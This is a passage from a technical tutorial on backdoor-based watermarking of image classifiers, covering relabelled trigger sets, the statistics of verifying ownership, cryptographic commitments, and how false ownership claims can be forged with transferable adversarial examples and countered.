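Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, a paper they revised in 2026, put this conflict in terms of information. One answer out of C classes can carry at most log C of information, which is 3.3 bits for ten classes. If Ŷ is the model's answer, Y the true class and W an independently chosen planted label, then

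I(Ŷ; W | Y) ≤ log C − I(Ŷ; Y),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The more reliably the answer reveals the true class, the less room it has for the planted label. For the triggers themselves this is hardly surprising, since the owner wants the model to get them wrong. The inequality does not show how many other pictures the model will also get wrong, so that question needs experiments.

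Hu and colleagues rotated 250 CIFAR-10 images from a single class and used them as triggers. Test accuracy fell from 93.83% to 91.55% when the triggers had random labels, and to 82.52% when they all had the same wrong label. Each class is a tenth of the test set, so misclassifying every image in one class would lower accuracy by at most 10 points, less than the 11.31 points lost with the fixed label. The fixed label must therefore have damaged other classes too. In a separate comparison, abstract images like those used in the 2018 method lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 94.1%.

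By this comparison, relabelled images seem to reduce accuracy about four times as much. But the comparison is unfair because the 250 pictures were rotated and all came from one class, which concentrates the contradictory labels there. Kallas and Furon used unaltered training images with independently drawn labels and found smaller losses. On MNIST, accuracy fell by 0.05 points with 40 triggers and 0.24 with 128. The largest loss on CIFAR-10 was 0.66 points, and the loss reached 0.9 points when they adapted a model already trained on ImageNet. The loss therefore seems modest for about a hundred triggers, although it is probably larger than for abstract images.

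Relabelled images may also be harder to embed as triggers. Kallas and Furon's CIFAR-10 model with 40 triggers had a recovery rate of 92.5%, and their MNIST models had rates of 82.5% to 87.5%, compared with 100% for the abstract images Adi and colleagues used in 2018. Part of the difference may come from repetition, since Adi and colleagues showed the network each trigger about ten times per epoch, while Kallas and Furon trained as usual after changing the labels.

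Average accuracy can hide mistakes on images close to the triggers. If a customer uploads a recompressed copy of the relabelled ship, or the next photograph from the same series, the model may classify it as a frog. An experiment by Kallas and Furon, who applied JPEG compression to the triggers before the model classified them, gives some idea of how far such mistakes extend. On MNIST, the recovery rate hardly changed, so the model also misclassified slightly altered copies. On CIFAR-10, it fell by as much as 32 points, which means that many of the mistakes there did not extend to compressed copies.

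Making the relabelled images more robust lowers the model's accuracy further. A 2023 method by Kim and colleagues, listed in *DeepTracer*, pushes each relabelled image away from the boundary where the model would switch to another class, so that small changes no longer alter the answer. Li and colleagues compared this method with plain relabelling of 100 random training images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 83.80% with Kim's method and 90.40% with plain relabelling. On ImageNet, it was 70.06% and 75.30%.

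### Choosing pictures that are already ambiguous

Li and colleagues try to reduce the contradiction by choosing the pictures more carefully. Their method, MAT, starts by training an unmarked model. For each training picture x with true class y, it computes the margin

max over j ≠ y of Mⱼ(x) − M_y(x),

where Mⱼ(x) is the model's score for class j. The margin is strongly negative when the model is sure of the true class and close to zero when another class almost wins. The owner takes the 100 pictures with the largest margins and gives each the label of its strongest rival class. A typical trigger might be a horse with the colouring of a dog, relabelled "dog". Few other pictures contradict such a label.

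Plain MAT reached 91.70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 66.02% on CIFAR-100, compared with 90.40% and 64.30% for randomly chosen triggers. On ImageNet it was slightly worse, at 74.94% against 75.30%. A fuller version also trains the model to represent each trigger like a typical member of its new class, which helps the watermark survive model extraction but lowers accuracy. When Li and colleagues used the clearest pictures as triggers in this version, instead of the most ambiguous ones, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.90% to 82.68%. This fits the idea that contradicting the most typical examples does the most harm.

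Ambiguous triggers are weaker evidence of copying. If a horse looks like a dog, an independently trained model may also call it a dog. Li and colleagues write that a conventionally trained model should score 0% on changed labels, but their figures suggest that this does not hold for MAT. After one extraction attack on CIFAR-10, the copy returned 52% of plain MAT's labels, and the statistical test against an unmarked model gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴. For Kim and colleagues' method, a recovery rate of only 46% gave 10⁻¹⁴. MAT's evidence was weaker despite the higher rate, presumably because the unmarked model already returned many of MAT's labels. Working backwards from the p-value, I estimate that it returned roughly a quarter of them. Random labels avoid most of this problem but reduce accuracy somewhat.

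### Who else holds the pictures

Anyone who has the original training data also has the trigger images, and a public data set such as CIFAR-10 is available to anybody. The data alone do not reveal which 100 of the 50,000 pictures are triggers or what their planted labels are. But because customers rarely upload an exact copy of a training picture by chance, an operator could treat every such copy as a possible test.

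The owner is worse off if the operator has both the labelled data and the marked model. Networks can fit their training sets almost perfectly, so the operator can classify all 50,000 pictures and list those where the model disagrees with the recorded label. If the model has learned the labels of all the ordinary pictures, the list is the trigger set, and the model's outputs are the planted labels. If it misses 2% of the ordinary pictures, the list has about 1,100 entries, which is still short enough to block. The same search would not find abstract triggers, because they are not in the data set. An owner who uses relabelled images should therefore take them from data that nobody else holds. The company in the running case could do this, since it sent its customer only the model file.

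Relabelled images also make more work for the verifier. Unlike an abstract image, a photograph has a true label, so the verifier has to confirm that the planted label is wrong. That is easy for a ship labelled "frog", but a blurred 32 × 32 pixel picture can be unclear, and a medical scan would need a specialist.

The two kinds of trigger set compare as follows.

| | Abstract images with random labels | Training images with changed labels |
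|---|---|---|
| Stealth towards customers | Customers almost never send anything similar | A near-copy of a trigger may get the planted label |
| Stealth towards the operator | Queries look out of place on a site for ordinary photographs | Queries look ordinary, unless the operator has the training data |
| Effect on accuracy (CIFAR-10) | Between a slight gain and a loss of 0.5 points | No loss with 30 triggers, up to 0.66 points with 40 to 128, and 2.28 with 250 rotated pictures from one class |
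| Ease of checking | No true label to rule out | The verifier must confirm that each label is wrong, and unchanged labels prove nothing |

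## How strong the evidence is when a suspect model returns the secret labels

Suppose the company in the running case planted 40 relabelled photographs in its classifier. It uploads all 40 to the web service, which returns the planted label for 33 of them. The operator calls this a coincidence. The company can calculate how unlikely such a coincidence is, provided it chose the labels at random.

### The probability of matching by accident

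Take s triggers and C classes, and suppose the owner drew each label independently, with every class equally likely. Suppose also that the suspect model has no connection with these labels. Whatever class it returns for the first picture, the owner's draw hits that class with probability 1/C. The same is true of the second picture, regardless of what happened with the first. The number of matches M therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in s tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/C. The probability of m or more matches is

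P(M ≥ m) = Σ (s choose j) × (1/C)ʲ × (1 − 1/C)ˢ⁻ʲ,

where the sum runs from j = m to s, and (s choose j) is the number of ways to pick j triggers out of s. Statisticians call this probability the p-value.

These probabilities soon become too small to read comfortably, so Kallas and Furon express them in bits, as R = −log₂ P(M ≥ m). Each extra bit halves the probability, so 20 bits correspond to about one in a million.

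Because the owner draws the labels at random, the formula holds even for a model that favours certain classes. *DeepTracer* reports that an unmarked CIFAR-10 model returned the owner's label for 9.66% of abstract images with random labels, close to the expected 10%. Nobody can calculate the rate in advance when all the images share one label, as the IBM group's unrelated pictures do. For those pictures, the paper reports rates of 18.56% on CIFAR-10 and 1.10% on Fashion-MNIST.

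An owner could instead train a few independent models and count how many of the secret labels they match. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) explains why such estimates fail in a related dispute, where someone wants to prove that a model was trained on their data. The accuser would have to know how the model would have behaved without that data. Finding out would require retraining it with the operator's own data and procedure, and outsiders have neither.

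Their solution is for the accuser to make a random choice beforehand. Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to an article, and a model later assigns that number a higher probability than every other nine-digit number. If the model never learned from the article, the chance of this is at most one in a billion, however the developer trained the model. Random trigger labels work the same way.

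### Two results worked through

For the company's 33 matches out of 40 with ten classes, the first term of the sum is

(40 choose 33) × 0.1³³ × 0.9⁷ ≈ 8.9 × 10⁻²⁷.

The terms for 34 to 40 matches add little, and the total probability is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁷, or about 2⁻⁸⁶. Even with seven misses, coincidence is not a serious explanation.

Even a low recovery rate can be decisive if there are many classes. After Adi and colleagues retrained a marked ImageNet model on CIFAR-10, it still returned 24 of the 100 planted labels. Those labels were drawn from 1,000 classes, so an unrelated model would match only 0.1 of them on average. Its probability of matching 24 or more is about 7 × 10⁻⁵⁰. With ten classes, an unrelated model would match 24 or more about once in 25,000 tries, so the same result would be suspicious but much weaker evidence.

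If the service returns the five highest-ranked labels for each image, the owner can also count how often the planted label is among them, which happens by chance at a rate of 5/C. For the retrained ImageNet model, 52 of the 100 planted labels were in the top five. The probability of this happening by chance is about 2⁻³⁰².

### How many triggers the owner needs

The exact formula is easy to evaluate on a computer, but it can't be solved directly for s. Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives a simpler bound. If r = m/s is the recovery rate, and r is above 1/C, then

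P(M ≥ m) ≤ exp(−2s(r − 1/C)²).

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most 2⁻ᴿ gives the size of the trigger set:

s ≥ R ln 2 / (2(r − 1/C)²).

Adi and colleagues also use Hoeffding's inequality to choose the size, but the formula in the preprint of their 2018 paper is wrong. In the notation used here, it reads s > R ln 2 / (1/C + ε − 1), where ε is the share of triggers that the model may miss. With ten classes and ε = 0.05, the denominator is −0.85, so even an empty trigger set would be large enough. Setting r = 1 − ε in the bound above gives the corrected form:

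s ≥ R ln 2 / (2(1 − ε − 1/C)²).

For 100 bits of evidence in this example, the owner needs 48 triggers. The slip does not affect the 2018 experiments, which used 100.

The next table gives the number of triggers needed for 20 bits with ten classes, at three recovery rates.

| Recovery rate | Triggers by Hoeffding's bound | Triggers by the exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 7 |
| 50% | 44 | 24 |
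| 25% | 309 | 128 |

An owner should plan for the recovery rate expected after a copier has altered the model, since the verifier will test the altered version. Seven triggers are enough only if that version still returns the secret label for all of them.

Hoeffding's bound errs on the safe side, so it is useful for planning. But it can badly understate the evidence from an actual test. It gives about 2⁻⁶¹ for the company's 33 matches, instead of 2⁻⁸⁶. For the 24 matches with 1,000 classes, it gives only 2⁻¹⁶, because it takes no account of how rare each single match is. The Chernoff bound does take account of it:

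P(M ≥ m) ≤ 2⁻ˢᴰ, with D = r log₂(rC) + (1 − r) log₂((1 − r)/(1 − 1/C)).

This bound gives 84 and 160 bits for the two examples, close to the exact 86 and 163. A verifier with a computer can calculate the exact value for a finished test and doesn't need either bound.

### Testing labels that the owner shuffled

The test for relabelled training images depends on how the owner changed the labels. If the owner drew each label independently from all C classes, the binomial formula applies unchanged. An accurate unmarked model will match the triggers that happened to draw their true label, but these make up 1/C of the set on average, which is the match rate expected by chance.

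If the owner drew only wrong labels, an accurate unmarked model will almost never match them, because it can match only when it misclassifies a photograph. With C classes, each mistake matches the owner's random label with probability 1/(C − 1). A ten-class model that is right 93% of the time would therefore match on about 0.07/9, or 0.8%, of the triggers.

The verifier can turn this into an exact test by counting only the w triggers to which the suspect model gives a wrong label. Accidental matches among these follow a binomial distribution with w trials and a rate of 1/(C − 1). Suppose the company planted only wrong labels, and the service gave the correct class for the seven photographs that did not match. Then w is 33, all 33 answers match the planted labels, and the probability of this happening by accident is 9⁻³³, or about 2⁻¹⁰⁵. This is stronger evidence than the 86 bits from the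 general formula, but the verifier and both parties have to agree on what the photographs show.

A permutation needs a permutation test. The owner has shuffled a fixed collection of labels, so the verifier compares the actual list with other shuffles of the same labels:

1. Record the suspect model's answers to all s triggers and count the matches m with the owner's list.
2. Shuffle the owner's labels at random and count the matches between the shuffled list and the same answers.
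3. Repeat step 2 N times, and let b be the number of shuffles with m or more matches.
4. Report (b + 1)/(N + 1) as the p-value.

If the model has no connection with the owner's list, that list is one more random shuffle and is unlikely to stand out from the others. Zhang, Das and colleagues prove more generally that if someone picks one item at random from a set of alternatives, independently of the model, the probability that the model ranks it among the top k is at most k divided by the number of alternatives. If the owner excluded shuffles in which a picture kept its true label, the verifier must exclude them too.

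Using the binomial formula here can lead to a false accusation. In the earlier example of 100 photographs with 55 ships, a permutation leaves 32.5 labels unchanged on average, and any accurate model matches those. If an honest competitor's model matches 33, the binomial formula with a rate of 1/10 gives a probability of about one in three billion for at least that many matches. Under the permutation test, about half of all shuffles produce at least that many. When the classes are equally common, the two tests nearly agree, because the number of matches has almost the same mean and spread under both.

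The number of shuffles limits how small the reported p-value can be. With 999,999 shuffles, the smallest possible value is one in a million. To report a smaller value, the verifier has to count the possible arrangements instead. If a model returns all 100 labels of a permuted set with ten of each class, the probability that a random arrangement would match them all is about one in 2 × 10⁹², or 307 bits. With independently drawn labels, it would be 332 bits.

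### What relabelled images achieved in practice

Kallas and Furon measured recovery rates in four settings, all with ten classes and independently drawn labels. In three, they trained networks from scratch on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the fourth, transfer learning, they took a network already trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layers and trained it on CIFAR-10. Each trigger set had 40, 64 or 128 pictures.

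They then fine-tuned the marked models gently and, separately, stored their weights at lower precision in three ways. The table gives the lowest recovery rate across these four changes, and the evidence in bits, rounded down.

| Setting | 40 triggers | 64 triggers | 128 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 82.5% (86 bits) | 89.1% (161 bits) | 87.5% (308 bits) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.0% (91 bits) | 87.5% (155 bits) | 89.8% (326 bits) |
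| CIFAR-10 | 92.5% (110 bits) | 85.9% (149 bits) | 89.8% (326 bits) |
| Transfer learning | 92.5% (110 bits) | 90.6% (167 bits) | 86.7% (302 bits) |

One entry differs from the published table, which lists 167 bits for MNIST with 64 triggers. A rate of 89.1% means 57 matches, which give 161 bits; 58 matches would give 167. The paper's text also gives 97 bits for MNIST with 40 triggers, but its table lists 86, which agrees with the exact formula.

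No setting recovered 100% of the labels, but every result is far stronger than a verifier could need to rule out coincidence. Each trigger contributed between two and three bits of evidence, out of a possible 3.3 with ten classes, so the number of triggers mattered more than the last few percentage points of recovery. The most damaging JPEG compression reduced the recovery rate on CIFAR-10 to 57.8% with 128 triggers, but this still gives 131 bits, more than the 110 bits from 40 triggers at 92.5%.

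### Testing many suspects

An owner who checks a thousand web services has a thousand chances of a false alarm. If each test has a false-alarm probability of α, the probability of at least one false alarm among N suspects is at most Nα. With 50 triggers and ten classes, the stricter threshold that Poursiami and colleagues use is 14 matches, which an unconnected model has a 0.029% chance of reaching. That is reasonable for one suspect, but for a thousand suspects the bound rises to 29%.

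The tests of different suspects are not independent when the owner uses the same trigger set for all of them. If 200 services run the same free model, they will all match or all fail. The bound of Nα holds even without independence.

An owner who scans N models can correct for this by requiring log₂ N extra bits. Kallas and Furon suppose that a verifier accepts a claim at 20 bits, which with ten classes takes 16 matches out of 40 triggers, 21 out of 64 or 32 out of 128. An owner who scans a million models should require 40 bits to keep the overall risk at about one in a million. With 40 triggers, this raises the requirement from 16 matches to 23, which all the models in the table above would easily meet.

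The same correction applies when an owner plants a different trigger set in each customer's copy and then tries every set on one suspect model. An owner with 50 customers would run 50 tests.

A verifier also has to see the whole trigger set, including the misses. An owner with 400 triggers and ten classes can expect about 40 accidental matches from any model. If the owner presents only those 40, the recovery rate appears to be 100%, and the formula gives a meaningless 10⁻⁴⁰. *DeepTracer* also selects its triggers, but it does so before the test, keeping only pictures that an unmarked model does not assign to the target class. This makes accidental matches rarer, but it also partly explains the 0% that the paper reports for unmarked models.

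### How the MPAI standard checks a trigger set

Trigger-based checking has also entered technical standards. MPAI (Moving Picture, Audio and Data Coding by Artificial Intelligence) is an international non-profit standards organisation founded in 2020. Its *Neural Network Watermarking – Technologies* (MPAI, 2026) describes and evaluates three ways of tracing a neural network, one of which follows Adi and colleagues. According to its May 2026 newsletter, MPAI has given this specification final approval and decided to submit it to the engineering association IEEE for adoption without changes.

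The owner embeds the watermark as in the 2018 method. In MPAI's illustration, an unwatermarked CIFAR-10 model classifies one trigger image as a frog with 10% confidence, while the watermarked model classifies it as a truck with 97% confidence. The tester then runs the whole trigger set through the suspect model and counts the watermark as found if the recovery rate is above 40%.

The strength of a given match rate as evidence depends on the number of triggers. With ten classes, an unconnected model returns the secret labels for at least 40% of 100 triggers with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, but for at least 40% of ten triggers about once in 78 tries. *DeepTracer* uses a threshold of 20%, chosen by comparing marked and unmarked models. This threshold is safe for its 2,000 triggers, but on 100 triggers with random labels, an unconnected ten-class model would reach it about once in 500 tries.

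The 40% threshold can also reject good evidence. When MPAI deleted the smaller half of the weights in a marked ResNet8, a small image classifier, the recovery rate fell to 30%. The specification does not give the number of triggers, but if there were 100, as in the 2018 paper, 30 matches would still provide 25 bits of evidence, with odds of about one in 40 million of occurring by chance. A standard that set a maximum p-value instead would avoid both problems.

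MPAI's earlier specification, *Neural Network Traceability* (2025), describes a test for detectors in which the tester takes M unmarked networks, makes D marked versions of each, alters all of them in the same way, and counts the detector's mistakes. The tester then divides the number of false alarms by the total number of networks, M × (D + 1). This makes the false-alarm rate look too low, because only the M unmarked networks can cause a false alarm. With ten unmarked networks and 90 marked ones, a detector that wrongly flagged every unmarked network would have a reported rate of 10% instead of 100%.

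Counting false positives is a useful check on the software, but confirming a rate of one in a million this way would take millions of tests. For random labels, the binomial formula gives the rate directly.

### What a match leaves open

A p-value of 2⁻⁸⁶ is the probability of getting at least this many matches by chance alone. It is not the probability that the operator is innocent, because a leaked trigger set, a mistake in the test or a dishonest claimant could also explain the matches, and is far more likely than 2⁻⁸⁶. Once the evidence passes about 40 bits (a p-value of 2⁻⁴⁰), adding triggers does little to strengthen the case, and the dispute depends on whether one of these other explanations is true.

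The suspect model could have learned the secret labels from the owner's data instead of from the owner's model. Suppose a former employee took the company's training set, including the 40 relabelled photographs, and the operator trained a new network on it. That network would also return the secret labels, although nobody had copied the classifier. *Data Taggants* (2024) uses this effect to show that someone trained a model on a particular data set. Its method alters the data so that models trained on it return secret labels for secret, randomly generated patterns. Returning secret labels can therefore be evidence that someone copied a model or that someone used the owner's data. Copying is more likely here because the company has sent out only its model file, but the company would have to show that its training data stayed in-house. Abstract images have the same weakness if the owner stores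 them with the rest of the training data.

A match also does not prove who copied the model. The operator may have bought it in good faith from the customer who leaked it.

Disclosing the trigger set causes a further problem, because anyone can then train on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues stress that the random choice must have no influence on the model under test, even indirectly. A model that was never trained on the Harry Potter books would still assign the name "Harry Potter" a higher probability than an invented alternative, because so many other websites mention it. Similarly, if the company's photographs and planted labels become public during a trial, later models may learn them from the web. Disclosure doesn't weaken the evidence against models trained before it, but the company will need unrevealed triggers to test later ones.

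The calculation assumes that the owner drew the labels without knowing the suspect model's answers, but it does not show who made the list or when. If a false claimant copies down 40 of those answers and presents them as secret labels, the binomial formula still gives 10⁻⁴⁰. Kallas and Furon therefore advise the verifier to assume at first that every claimant is an impostor, and to ask how much work it would take to fake the list.

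## Proving that the trigger set came first: commitments and false claims

Suppose the operator of the web service accuses the company of stealing the model. As evidence, it produces 40 photographs with odd labels and shows that the company's classifier gives nearly all of them those labels. But the operator found these photographs by searching for pictures that the finished model already classifies this way, and never trained a model on them. Anyone who holds a model can do the same, so a verifier has to find out whether the trigger set or the model came first.

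The search produces adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a network return a wrong label. Starting from a picture x and a wrong label y′, the false claimant looks for a change r that minimises

L(M(x + r), y′) + α‖r‖,

where L is the model's loss on the label y′ and the second term keeps the change small. The claimant finds r by backpropagation, with the weights of the model M held fixed. Kallas and Furon assume about 100 steps per picture, each costing as much as two ordinary predictions. Forty forged triggers therefore cost about 8,000 predictions, which is very little work for a graphics card.

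### The 2018 scheme

Adi and colleagues use commitments to guard against late forgeries. To commit to a secret x, the owner draws a random string r, computes c = Com(x, r) and publishes c. Later the owner opens the commitment by revealing x and r, and anyone can check them by recomputing c. The commitment is hiding if c reveals nothing about x, and binding if the owner cannot find a different secret that fits the same c.

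A commitment can be as simple as a hash of the secret together with a random string. The random string matters most for the labels, because if the owner hashed a label alone, anyone could hash all ten class names and see which one matches.

The scheme has three procedures:

1. KeyGen: The owner chooses n pictures and a label for each, and makes 2n commitments, one per picture and one per label. The pictures, labels and random strings form the marking key, which stays secret. The commitments form the verification key, which the owner publishes.
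2. Mark: The owner trains the pictures and labels into the model.
3. Verify: The owner gives the marking key to the verifier. The verifier checks that every label is wrong, that every commitment opens correctly, and that the suspect model returns the planted label for all but a small share ε of the pictures. A single failure in either of the first two checks defeats the claim.

For 100 pictures, the verification key consists of 200 short strings. At 32 bytes each, that is 6,400 bytes, less than a small photograph.

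Adi and colleagues want the owner to publish these strings before any test, on a timestamped bulletin board such as a blockchain, so that nobody can make up a key after seeing a model. Publishing before the test is not quite enough, because a false claimant could download a model, forge a trigger set, publish the commitments and wait a month before claiming ownership. The company should therefore publish before it sends its file to the customer, and the verifier should compare the date of the commitments with the date on which the disputed model first existed.

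The check for wrong labels prevents a simpler fraud. Without it, a claimant could commit today to 100 ordinary photographs with their correct labels, which would match the output of every accurate classifier trained later. The verifier has to apply the check to every photograph, but an abstract image that shows nothing the model should recognise passes with any label. The check therefore does not stop a claimant who has guessed how networks tend to label such images.

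### What the scheme is supposed to guarantee

Adi and colleagues define four properties, most of them as a game that an attacker should almost never win:

- Functionality preservation: The marked model is about as accurate as the same model without the mark.
- Non-trivial ownership: Someone who knows the method, but has not seen the model, cannot prepare keys in advance that pass verification on it.
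- Unremovability: Someone who has the marked model and the published commitments cannot produce an equally accurate model that fails verification.
- Unforgeability: Someone who has the published commitments, but not the marking key, cannot use those commitments to claim the model.

None of these properties covers the operator's forged photographs. Non-trivial ownership covers only keys that a claimant made before seeing the model, and unforgeability covers only claims made under the owner's own commitments. The operator made its list after seeing the model and would publish new commitments for that list. Only the dated publication prevents this forgery, and it appears in a remark on implementation, outside the proof.

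### The proof and what it assumes

The proof of non-trivial ownership works by counting matches. Suppose verification allows 5% misses, so a claimant with 100 pictures needs 95 matches. Because the commitments are binding, the claimant cannot change the labels later. If the pictures have true labels, the committed labels are wrong, so a model with a 5% error rate would match at most about five. If the pictures have no true labels, the proof assumes that the model returns every class equally often, so with ten classes it would match about ten.

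Real networks do not behave this evenly. *ChainMarks* reports that a CIFAR-10 classifier put 99.62% of ten million random inputs in one class and none in five others. A CIFAR-100 classifier put 94.33% in one class and none in 49 others. Random labels protect an honest owner from this bias, but a false claimant could commit to 100 pictures of noise and give them all the label that networks seem to produce most often. The fraud would work if independently trained networks tended to put noise in the same class, but these figures do not show whether they do.

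The other half of the argument also has a weakness, because it assumes that a model with a low overall error rate will make few errors on the pictures the claimant picked. This assumption fails for adversarial examples.

To prove unremovability, Adi and colleagues replace the published commitments one by one with commitments to an unrelated trigger set. Because a commitment hides its contents, an attacker cannot notice the exchange and remains practically as likely to succeed. Anyone who can remove the mark with the commitments could therefore also remove it without them. Adi and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the backdoor is persistent, meaning that a method able to strip it from an accurate model could, in the same time, make even a useless model accurate. Under this assumption, removing the mark is as hard as training a model from scratch.

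The theorem shows that a mark is secure if the backdoor is persistent. Adi and colleagues do not prove that backdoors in real networks are persistent. Only experiments can test that assumption, and their fine-tuning experiments support it for the attacks they tried.

The argument for unforgeability is stronger. To claim a model under the owner's commitments, an attacker would have to open them, which would mean breaking the commitment scheme.

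### Checking a claim more than once

After verification, the verifier knows every picture and label in the trigger set. If these leak, the operator can retrain the model on the same pictures with other labels and remove the watermark. Adi and colleagues consider this disclosure acceptable when the verifier is a judge or another trusted party. For public verification, an owner could embed several trigger sets and reveal one each time, but embedding too many reduces the model's accuracy.

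They also sketch a method that would allow any number of public checks. It has to solve two problems, proving that the labels are wrong and proving that the model returns them, without revealing the triggers in use. A computer cannot settle whether a label is wrong, because someone has to look at the picture. The sketch therefore uses cut-and-choose, in which the owner prepares too many triggers and sacrifices some for inspection. With n = 100, it works as follows:

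1. The owner prepares 4n = 400 pictures with labels and commits to all of them.
2. A coin toss for each pair decides whether the owner must open it.
3. The verifier inspects the opened pairs, about 200, and rejects the key if any label is correct.
4. The owner trains only the unopened pairs, also about 200, into the model.

If the owner cheated by including k correctly labelled pictures, the verifier opens none of them with probability 2⁻ᵏ. For k = 100 this is about 10⁻³⁰, so the verifier can be confident that at least half of the unopened pairs have wrong labels.

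The owner can derive the coin tosses from a hash of the commitments, which anyone can recompute, so no verifier has to be present. However, a dishonest owner can change a commitment and hash again until the tosses come out in their favor. Hiding 20 bad pictures succeeds once in a million attempts, which a computer can easily make, so the scheme has to use many more pictures.

The owner then uses a zero-knowledge argument, which convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The owner proves that they can open the remaining commitments and that the model returns the committed labels for nearly all of the trigger inputs in them. Both sides write this statement as a logical circuit that contains the model.

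The circuit requires the model's weights, so the company could not use this method against a web page that returns one word. The owner also has to publish half of the pictures. This is harmless if they are abstract images, but if they are relabelled training images, it exposes part of the training data. In 2018, Adi and colleagues left finding a practically efficient version as an open problem.

### Deriving the labels from a hash

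Kallas and Furon object that the 2018 paper binds pictures to labels with commitments, yet "strangely enough, adversarial examples are not considered". They want the trigger set itself to show that nobody fitted it to a finished model. They raise the work of forging one in three levels:

- At level 0, the owner generates the labels from a secret key, as described earlier. A claimant can pick any key, generate labels and alter the pictures until the model returns them.
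- At level 1, each label comes from a hash of the picture and the key, reduced to one of the c classes. Altering a picture now changes its label. But the claimant can first make an adversarial example for some class, then flip the last bit of a random pixel until the hash gives that class too. This takes about c attempts and hardly ever changes the model's answer.
- At level 2, the owner hashes all s pictures together and derives all the labels from the result. Flipping one bit in one picture redraws every label, so the claimant can no longer fix the pictures one at a time.

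The table below gives the expected work, where ω_F is the computation for one prediction, ω_H is the computation for one hash, t is the number of steps needed to make an adversarial example, and R is the number of bits of evidence. The last column assumes 40 triggers, ten classes, 100 steps and the 86 bits that the company obtained from 33 matches.

| Level | Work to forge a trigger set | Example |
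|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2stω_F | 8,000 predictions |
| 1 | s(2tω_F + cω_H) | 8,000 predictions and 400 hashes |
| 2 | s(2tω_F + 2ᴿω_H) | 8,000 predictions and 3 × 10²⁷ hashes |

At level 0, stronger evidence takes the forger little extra work, because the number of triggers and the work both grow only in proportion to R. At level 2, every extra bit of evidence doubles the number of hashes. Adversarial examples then don't help, because the forger could just as well take any 40 pictures, write down the model's answers and try one key after another.

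This makes the threshold more important. Kallas and Furon use 20 bits as an example, at which a forger needs about 42 million hashes. An ordinary computer can do that in minutes, although they treat it as a serious obstacle. Twenty bits are therefore enough to rule out an accidental match but not a forged one. A verifier who wants to rule out both might ask for 80 bits, which with ten classes requires 32 matches out of 40. The company's 33 matches would be just enough, and a larger trigger set would leave more room for misses.

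### How much the dates already settle

The objection is weaker against an owner who published its commitments early, because a claimant needs the finished model for this kind of search. If the company dated its commitments before it sent out the model file, the operator's commitments must be later, and the verifier can dismiss them. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reach the same conclusion about every forgery that starts from an existing model.

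However, timestamps protect only people who have them. In Liu and colleagues' procedure, the verifier compares the claimant's timestamp with that of the accused, if the accused has one. A developer who has never heard of watermarking won't have one, so someone could download that developer's model, forge a trigger set, publish commitments and then sue. The developer would need other evidence of the model's age, such as the launch date of a service. A verifier who insisted on level 2 would not have to rely on such evidence.

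Comparing dates does not expose every false claim. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a picture altered to fool one network also fools others trained for the same task. A claimant can make such pictures with their own networks, commit to them, and later claim ownership of models that other people train.

Liu and colleagues tested this with 100 false triggers. For CIFAR-10, they split the data into two halves and trained the claimant's network on one and the victim's on the other. The claimant also trained ten helper networks and altered each picture so that it fooled all ten. No pixel value changed by more than 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and the pictures remained easy to recognise. For ImageNet, they used ten randomly chosen classes and eight helpers.

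The table shows how many of the false labels the victim's model returned. The claimant either accepted whatever wrong label was easiest to reach or aimed for one fixed in advance.

| Data | What claimant and victim shared | Easiest wrong label | Label fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Neither data nor network design | 94.3% | 69.3% |
| | Network design | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| | Training data | 99.0% | 78.3% |
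| ImageNet, ten classes | Neither data nor network design | 72.6% | 87.6% |
| | Network design | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| | Training data | 84.6% | 89.0% |

Every result in the table is above the strictest acceptance threshold that Liu and colleagues considered for the method of Adi and colleagues, which was 48% on CIFAR-10 and 32% on ImageNet. The binomial calculation would make the evidence for these false claims look overwhelming. With ten classes, 94 matches out of 100 have a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁸⁶, but that figure assumes random labels, and the claimant chose easy ones. Requiring random labels would not be enough, because 69 matches still have a probability below 10⁻⁴⁴.

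The attack takes little computing time. Making the CIFAR-10 triggers took 13.6 minutes on one graphics card, plus 18 minutes for each helper. The claimant's network can also be less accurate than the victim's. One with 75.0% accuracy beat the researchers' middle threshold against a model with 86.3%.

They also falsely claimed ownership of the model behind Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service for analysing faces. The model returned 68.4% of the false labels, and the strictest threshold was 59%. This result is less impressive than the others because the task had only two classes. If the labels had been random, an unrelated model would have matched half of them on average, and would have matched 68 or more out of 100 about once in 5,000 tries.

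The results do not apply directly to every trigger set. The researchers appear to have altered ordinary pictures of the kind each model was trained on, so the experiment is more relevant to relabelled training images than to abstract ones. An honest set of relabelled images contains unaltered photographs, which the verifier can compare with the originals if they come from a public data set. The verifier cannot check private photographs this way because no public original exists.

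### What a verifier can do about false claims

The most practical defence that Liu and colleagues propose is for the verifier to train a few independent models and run the trigger set on them. If these models also produce the trigger labels, a match is not evidence of copying. In the company's case, a court's expert could train several classifiers on public photographs. These should match about 10% of the trigger labels if the company drew them honestly at random, or under 1% if it used only wrong labels, whereas transferable adversarial examples would fool most of the classifiers. A persistent claimant might use repeated disputes to learn how the expert's models behave, so the researchers recommend limiting the number of claims or charging for them.

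Alternatively, the verifier could choose the triggers and give them to the owner before training. This would prevent the fraud, but every owner would have to contact the verifier about every model, even those nobody ever disputes.

Potential victims can also make their models more resistant through adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with correct labels to the training data. On CIFAR-10, this cut false matches from 94.3% to 32.5%, still above the middle threshold of 29%, and lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%.

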